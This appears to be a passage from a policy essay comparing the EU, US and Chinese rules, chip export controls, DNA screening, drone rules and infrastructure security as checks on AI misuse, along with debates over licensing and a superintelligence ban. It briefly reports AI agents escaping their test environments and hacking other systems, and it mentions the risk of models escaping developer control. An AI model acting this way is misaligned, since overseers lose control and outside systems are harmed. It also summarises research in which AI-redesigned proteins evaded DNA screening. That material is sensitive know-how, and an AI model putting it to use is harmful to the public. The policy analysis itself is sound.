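The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €60 billion could owe €1.8 billion, enough to matter even to a very large developer. But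 withdrawing an open-weight model from the market can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The Act's first big test may be a case that involves no misuse. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission has little power over a developer's most capable model during the months before anyone outside has examined it.

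The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps keep a power grid or a machine safe. These duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, the Commission can fine the developer of a large model for poor testing, but the Act does much less about a utility that carelessly connects the model to its pumps.

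### American promises and state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

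California, New York and Illinois have gone further, passing laws on the most capable models that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, mostly requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report critical incidents to the state. It doesn't require state approval before a model is released. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small next to the EU's 3 percent.

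In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. California was the hardest hit because it had passed more of these laws than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

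Congress may take up AI legislation in January 2027, when Democrats gain control of both chambers. A spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised a comprehensive bill. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, said he expected the administration to veto anything that passed (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal law would then need many Republican votes.

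The federal government has been much more willing to use its export powers. In June it effectively took two Claude models offline by requiring licences for foreign users, when it had no law on how to test them. Export law lets officials act within days, but it restricts products based on who receives them and where, so it is poorly suited to a model that an American criminal could misuse just as easily as a foreign user could.

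### China's rules and the controls on chips

China regulates AI services more directly. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Much of this is censorship, but regulators could use the same process to check for help with weapons. In November 2026, China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to introduce safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The rules on public services do little about someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on their own computer.

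American controls on chips are meant to slow the development of such models. Since 2022, companies have needed licences to send many of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could still rent the chips in other countries, so a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

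These controls restrict who can train a large model, which takes thousands of chips running for months. They do almost nothing to stop someone from using a finished model, which may need only a few chips. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain the company's chips, according to PBS News (December 2026).

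The evidence on the controls' effect is mixed. After four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Without them, it might have been level or even ahead. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to the rented chips. If that is right, the new rule could give defenders extra months before the next powerful model is available to everyone, unless another developer fills the gap.

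### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer belongs to a real laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. These checks are a serious obstacle for the novice who worries AI developers most, a person who has good instructions from a chatbot but doesn't belong to an institution.

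Screening is a much smaller obstacle for an established laboratory. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases had links to state-supported institutions, so their orders would probably look legitimate. The group behind the bird flu project may not have needed to order the virus at all. Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, and it is voluntary in much of the world. An American framework from 2024 tied it to federal research money, which left out private buyers. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

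Direct evidence indicates that screening has been unreliable. In late 2023, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) sent 38 suppliers lightly disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. The researchers had the expertise to disguise the orders, so a novice might have done worse, but a chatbot could supply some of that expertise.

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI design tools can propose a protein with much the same shape and a different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, then ran tens of thousands of variants through several screening programs. The programs detected the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

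The researchers told the suppliers about the weakness and worked with them on updates before publishing, and they put their most sensitive data behind an application process. After the updates, the screening programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did the whole study on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. The result is fairly encouraging because a few companies could fix most of the weakness by updating their software, but the updates help only where suppliers screen at all.

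### Controls on chemicals and components

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and member states declare what they hold and accept inspections. Export licences cover many of the same substances. These controls make it hard to buy a listed ingredient in quantity without attracting attention. They work less well for chemicals that industry uses by the tonne, and a list can't include a molecule that nobody has thought of. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Programs that design new toxic molecules make this delay more worrying, although someone still has to make the molecule, often from listed ingredients.

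Controls on components have a longer and rather discouraging record. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign-made components. Many were chips also used in household products. Such parts pass through several traders, each of whom can claim not to know where they end up.

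Export controls that fail to stop a purchase can still raise its price. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of controlled goods for Russian buyers by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. At those prices, a budget that would have bought 100 parts in 2021 buys about 53. The increase matters far more to an army that needs thousands of missiles than to a group that needs one circuit board.

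Export controls also create evidence of attempts to evade them. The Moscow procurement manager who bought sensors with Claude's help had to write to suppliers, misleading them about who would receive the sensors, and then write an explanation of the arrangement for a director. Without the controls, the manager would have had no reason to write either document, and Anthropic would have seen only price comparisons.

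### Rules for drones

Aviation authorities regulate drones mainly to prevent accidents. In the United States, most owners have to register their drones, and most registered drones have to broadcast an identity and position in flight through a system called Remote ID. Police can use these broadcasts to find a careless hobbyist near an airport. Some manufacturers have also built in maps of forbidden areas, but in January 2025 DJI, the largest maker, replaced its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

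A person who plans an attack has no reason to register a drone, and a home-built drone broadcasts an identity only if its builder wants it to. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that many police forces knew little about Remote ID, the system for these broadcasts, and had limited means of using it. The rules still help a little, because when nearly all lawful drones are broadcasting, guards can pay more attention to one that isn't.

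American aviation rules don't cover indoor flights, so they didn't apply to the drone that Andon Labs used to find and follow a person around an office, even though stalking is one of the more likely misuses of that ability. Laws on stalking and privacy do apply, but they can be enforced only after the victim notices.

The hard limits on someone writing drone software are probably the hardware and the defences at the target. A defender can use a net or a jammer without knowing who wrote the code. Jammers may become less useful as AI systems get better at navigating without GPS, which was still difficult for even the best model in Anthropic's simulated tests.

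### Basic security for industrial plants

The cheapest controls are those that protect the target. A utility can replace default passwords, keep plant controls off the public internet, separate them from the office network and train staff to run the pumps by hand. At the Monterrey water utility, a password the attacker failed to guess was enough to stop the attack.

In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US officials thought the attackers had probably got into such devices through default passwords. Staff limited the damage by switching to manual operation, and the water supply was never in danger. The attackers didn't need AI or much skill, so changing a password would have done more good than any restriction on a model.

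These measures are much weaker against someone with a valid login, such as a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a contractor's password. They also take staff time, which small utilities lack. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected broke basic legal requirements, and that some still used default passwords. In 2023 the agency had told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued.

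Plants are also adding AI of their own. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. An AI system with access to plant controls could help staff notice an intruder, but it is also another system an intruder could take over.

### Testing, and the power to stop training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to regulate the model as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers build and test it. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes a law with five elements.

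Under Amodei's proposal, as Stanton reports it, developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, or the training itself, through a defined process. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next; Anthropic already makes its models wait 14 days. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

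His best argument is that voluntary caution fails if one company defects. Boulanin and colleagues also call risk management a collective action problem that needs governments. A power to stop training could prevent some harms that no later control can, because a model that was never trained can't be stolen.

The power would still be limited by the tests it relies on, which miss abilities and can't reveal what users intend. Anthropic's earlier draft bill would also have set a very high bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Conventional weapons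 are not included, so a model that was excellent at guiding missiles would apparently not qualify, although Anthropic had caught people using Claude for missile guidance a month earlier.

A high bar has a legitimate purpose, because officials with vague powers could punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after losing two models for 19 days in June. The wording in Amodei's November essay, "unacceptable risk to the public", is broader. It would cover missiles but give officials much more discretion.

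### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies are asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He thinks the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If testing cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 200 percent for one that takes in $5 million.

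A law can avoid most of the costs to start-ups by exempting small developers. California applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the EU uses a computing threshold, and Amodei's proposals also apply to leading models. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off, because exempting a start-up also leaves its models untested.

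Sacks's second argument is harder to answer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for an exemption from competition law or an approval process that would replace product liability. A company with official approval could tell a court that it had done everything the government asked. The draft bill would also have overridden some state AI laws, which gives his suspicion some support.

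Liability makes companies pay for harm whether or not officials predicted it. On December 9, 2026, new EU rules will extend strict liability for defects to software producers. An injured person will have to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

Sacks's alternative, liability, suits a robot that hits someone better than it suits deliberate misuse. The victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to trace it to a particular model and show that the model was defective, rather than merely useful to a criminal. Liability also deters too little when the damage exceeds what a company owns. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. For harms this large, liability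 gives such a company about a tenth of the incentive it should have, even if every victim wins in court.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. The argument for the ban is that if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, it may be too late to test it after someone has built it. Even the leaders of OpenAI wrote in November that a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen.

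A ban would be easier to defend if lawmakers could say clearly what it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the traits listed in the proposed ban already describe existing systems. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, although a country that had stopped its own companies might find it easier to ask others to stop.

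The ban targets the wrong systems to remedy misuse, because the rocket developers, the thieves of company data and the intruder in Monterrey all used models far short of superintelligence. A pause would help somewhat by keeping their tools from improving, but they could still use the existing versions.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI companies and many of their critics focus too much on the model. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping the technology from dangerous people can't be the main defence. They want many kinds of defence, and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They also want institutions to change. In medicine, for example, they would look for ways to speed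 up drug testing rather than accept today's trials as a fixed limit on what AI can contribute.

Controls at the point of harm support a good part of this argument. Patched programs, better passwords and updated DNA screening tools work against people who use a stolen account or an open-weight model. They are also useful if the predictions about AI turn out to be wrong, because criminals attacked water plants before chatbots existed.

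Resilience depends on thousands of organisations doing routine work that many have put off for years. The EPA could not keep cybersecurity in its water inspections. Some harms also leave little time to recover; an engineered virus, for example, could spread for months before anyone had a vaccine. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but says it should not excuse a failure to prevent risks earlier, and it recommends several layers of defence. Its formula for risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, so cutting each by a third would leave about 30 percent of the original risk (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

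Kapoor and colleagues also favour a mix of defences, so they disagree with Amodei more about where to direct additional money and political attention than about whether to test models. For computer attacks they are probably right, since the work still to be done is mostly patching and basic security. For biology, the case for testing and restricting models is stronger, because people die when the response is late and few people need the dangerous details.
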